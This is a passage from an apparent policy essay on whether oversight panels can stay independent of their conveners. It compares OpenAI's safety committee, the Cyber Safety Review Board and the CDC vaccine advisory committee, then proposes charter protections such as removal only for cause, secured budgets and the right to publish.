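It is unclear whether the committee had a role in OpenAI's pauses in 2026. In August the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* presents this as a decision by Altman and the company, and doesn't mention the committee. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays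 latest model over security concerns* (2026). She did not say whether the committee had set or applied that bar.

The committee had the final say on releasing an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at the start of September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). When that article appeared, Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent security incidents, and OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.

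The committee may have pushed for every one of these pauses, or managers may have told it about them afterwards. Its known power over releases would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal tests. Christiano wrote that people should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, outsiders can give OpenAI some credit for pausing, but can't yet credit the committee.

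### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated serious cyberattacks in the US, much as accident investigators study plane crashes. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and it began work in February 2022. Its members included officials from agencies such as the FBI and experts from companies such as Google and Palo Alto Networks. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, and the homeland security secretary decided every two years whether to renew it.

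Its best-known report, published in April 2024, showed that a panel with industry members could criticise a powerful company. Chinese hackers had broken into US officials' email accounts through Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and needed to overhaul its security culture. Heather Adkins, the board's deputy chair, worked for Google, one of Microsoft's main competitors. She recused herself, and another member took over her role for that review.

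Recusal dealt with one company's interest in the findings, but not with the government's interest in which cases the board reviewed. Biden had ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers broke into federal agencies through compromised software. The Department of Homeland Security instead gave it a different first case, a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, and the board never carried out the SolarWinds review Biden had ordered. The Log4j flaw was serious and deserved a review, but the change was an early sign that the board's convener could steer it away from a case that might embarrass the government.

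In late 2024 the board began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the department's acting secretary ended all memberships on its advisory committees. This removed the board's private-sector members before they had finished the investigation.

The government issued the order to prevent the misuse of resources and focus the department on national security. The order covered every advisory committee in the department, so it wasn't necessarily aimed at this board, and members could apply to return. But the board's investigation concerned national security and was already under way. The government could have let the board finish while reviewing the other committees.

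### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Its recommendations affect which vaccines insurers must pay for, so manufacturers have a lot of money at stake. The health secretary appoints its voting members, usually for overlapping terms of four years.

The health department postponed the committee's February 2025 meeting. On 27 May the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced without waiting for the committee's advice that the CDC would no longer recommend Covid vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. On 9 June he removed all 17 voting members, saying that persistent conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp for vaccines. He named eight replacements two days later, one of whom withdrew before the new committee first met.

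Kennedy could point to some real failures. In 2000, a congressional report found that four of the eight members who had voted on guidelines for a rotavirus vaccine had ties to companies developing such vaccines. The manufacturer had withdrawn that vaccine in 1999, after doctors linked it to bowel obstruction in infants. In 2009, the health department's inspector general found that 97% of the 2007 disclosure forms from the CDC's outside advisers were incomplete, and that the CDC had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts for 64% of the advisers. These figures covered all the CDC's advisory committees, and an incomplete form isn't proof of a conflict, but they showed that the CDC supervised its advisers poorly.

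He also argued, more subtly, that most members probably meant well but worked in a system whose incentives favoured the industry. Disclosure forms largely miss this kind of professional stake.

However, published data don't support removing every member over financial conflicts. In 2025, Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that the share of the committee's members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. On a committee of 17, 5% is roughly one person. Most of the recent conflicts involved research funding, and personal payments to members had become rare. The true rate could be higher, since these figures cover only declared conflicts, but the government did not publish findings that each of the 17 had undeclared ones.

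Votes at the FDA suggest that a tie to a single company can influence members' decisions, so the committee needed conflict-of-interest rules, which it already had. The health secretary could have tightened those rules or removed particular members after showing what each had done wrong.

The department also gave a reason unrelated to conflicts. The previous administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and without the removals the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. This is a serious democratic argument, since voters may expect a new government to change the advice it gets. But it applies equally to members with no conflicts, and the government should have defended the removals on democratic grounds.

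Replacing every member also doesn't remove professional stakes. Reuters reported that two of the new members had earned fees as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. If past industry money is a reason to distrust a reviewer, money from the industry's opponents deserves the same scrutiny, though the fees don't prove that these two would vote badly.

### Terms to settle before anyone is appointed

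Some protections would have changed particular cases.

| Protection | Case it would have changed most | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Google's council | Members with guaranteed seats for 2019 could have met while the dispute over James continued |
| Removal only for cause | Vaccine committee | Kennedy would have had to prove misconduct or a serious conflict member by member |
| Own budget | Cyber Safety Review Board | With secure seats as well, members could have hired staff and finished the Salt Typhoon report |
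| Right to publish | OpenAI's committee | Kolter could have said whether it had delayed a release |
| Published dissents | AGI panel | Readers could have seen whether experts chosen by each company voted in that company's favour |

Fixed terms give panel members little protection unless the convener also needs a good reason to remove them. The vaccine committee's members had fixed terms and lost their seats anyway. The panel's charter should list the grounds for removal, such as hiding an interest, leaking confidential material or repeatedly missing meetings. Someone other than the convener should decide whether a member has done any of these things. A retired judge could hear most cases within a month, and the panel could suspend the member in the meantime.

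Allowing removal only for cause also protects bad members, including any whom a previous convener appointed for their loyalty. Staggered terms limit the damage. If a nine-member panel has three-year terms, with three seats up each year, a new government or chief executive could appoint three members in the first year and a majority by the end of the second. That seems a fair compromise, because the existing members could finish the reviews they had started.

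The convener should not be able to renew these terms. The European Commission can renew the EU panel's two-year terms, which gives members a reason to please it as the end of a term approaches. A non-renewable three-year term would avoid this and also bring in people with more recent knowledge of AI.

The money for a panel's whole term should go to a university or trustee before the panel starts work, because a separate budget line offers too little protection if the convener can cancel it. The panel's chair should be able to spend the money on staff without asking the convener. O'Brien quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, who was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee if it could hire staff. Four busy directors who rely on the company's employees to prepare their papers will struggle to discover anything those employees leave out.

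Giving a panel the right to publish does not have to expose trade secrets. At a minimum, a company's safety committee could publish each year how many releases it considered, how many delays it requested and how many times the company overruled it. OpenAI could start immediately, and the figures would answer the question Kolter declined to answer. The panel should also be able to publish its reasons after a neutral person has checked them for dangerous or confidential details.

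Published dissents, which the UN panel's first report also lacked, are most useful to readers when they appear with the members' declared interests. But some members may speak less freely if they know the public will see how they voted, so a panel could allow unsigned dissents, as long as it published how many members voted each way and how many in each group had declared an interest.

None of these five protections would have made the Cyber Safety Review Board examine SolarWinds. A panel needs some control over its own agenda to examine a case that its convener has not chosen. The convener could choose most of the cases, and a third of the members could add one case each year. The convener would have to supply the same documents and staff time for that case as for any other.

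A charter still can't entirely prevent a convener from closing the whole panel, because a company can change its contracts and a legislature can repeal a law. But the charter can require six months' public notice and let members use that time to publish a final report on unfinished work. With that notice, Google's council would have had time for at least one meeting, and the cyber board could have told telephone companies what it had learned so far about the hackers in their networks.
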